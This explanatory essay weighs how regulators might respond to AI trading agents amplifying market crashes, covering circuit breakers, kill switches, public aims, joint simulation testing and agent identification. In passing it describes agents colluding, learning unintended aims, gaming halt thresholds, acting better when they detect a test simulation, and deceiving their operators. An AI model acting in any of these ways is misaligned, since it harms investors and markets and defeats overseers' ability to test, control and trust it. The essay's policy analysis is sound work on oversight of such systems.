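The Bank has sounded more worried in public over the past year. In October 2025, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall had told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first was about current use and the second about what agents could do.

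The Financial Policy Committee, on which Hall sits, published an assessment that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments even if each system pursues its intended objective. The committee considers their use in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. That seems sensible, given that 46% of firms in the Bank's latest survey had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.

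### Objections to acting before the diagnosis

A trading halt can speed up the selling it is meant to stop. A trader who wants to sell and sees the market down 6%, with a halt due at 7%, has a reason to sell immediately rather than risk being unable to. In the earlier model of a feedback loop, bad news worth 1% lowers the price by 5% if g is 0.8. If fear of a halt raises g to 0.9, the same news would lower the price by 10%, which is enough to trigger the halt that a 5% fall would not have triggered.

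China's new circuit breaker seems to have added to the selling in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the second time, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the pause ending. Regulators then suspended the breaker and said it had drawn prices toward the limit. But investors were already nervous about the economy, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so nobody can say how much of the selling the breaker caused.

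AI agents might make this problem worse because they could quickly estimate the chance of a halt and, if built on similar models, reach similar answers. An agent could learn to profit by pushing prices toward the threshold. Keeping the exact threshold secret might help, but it would make ordinary investors less certain about when they could trade.

It is also hard to decide when to use a kill switch. If it operates only when AI models are at fault, someone must diagnose the crash within minutes, which investigators of the 2010 crash could not do in years. A switch triggered by price moves needs no diagnosis. It also works against misaligned agents, since an exchange can refuse their orders without their cooperation. But it would be a faster or broader circuit breaker, with the same drawbacks. Stopping only the AI agents might be worse than stopping everyone, because the agents could be supplying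 many of the remaining bids.

Whether to give agents public aims depends even more on the diagnosis. If the crash came from well-aligned agents that all sold too fast, teaching them to sell more cautiously would probably help. The rule would have to bind every firm, since a firm whose agent alone held back would lose money to its rivals. If the crash came from agents that had learned aims nobody intended, adding a public aim would rely on developers' ability to teach agents the aims they intend, which had just failed. The language models that divided a market despite a written ban show how weak such an instruction can be without enforcement.

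An aim such as "keep the market stable" is also hard to define. Prices should fall when companies lose value, and agents that all refused to sell on bad news would only delay the fall. Giving every agent the same definition would also make their behaviour more alike.

The case for testing agents together before firms use them depends less on what caused the failure. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* describes Hall's 2024 proposal to train and test trading agents in simulated markets with many other agents. Such tests could reveal agents that all sell at once or an agent that profits from panics, though an agent that detected the simulation might behave better there than in a real market.

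Identifying the agents behind trades would also help, whatever caused the failure. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish whom each agent represented and what authority it had. A regulator could go further and announce in advance that firms must preserve their agents exactly as they were on the day of any market-wide halt. It could also decide in advance that if tests show one firm's agent deceiving its operator, every firm using the same model must limit what its agents can trade until further tests clear them.
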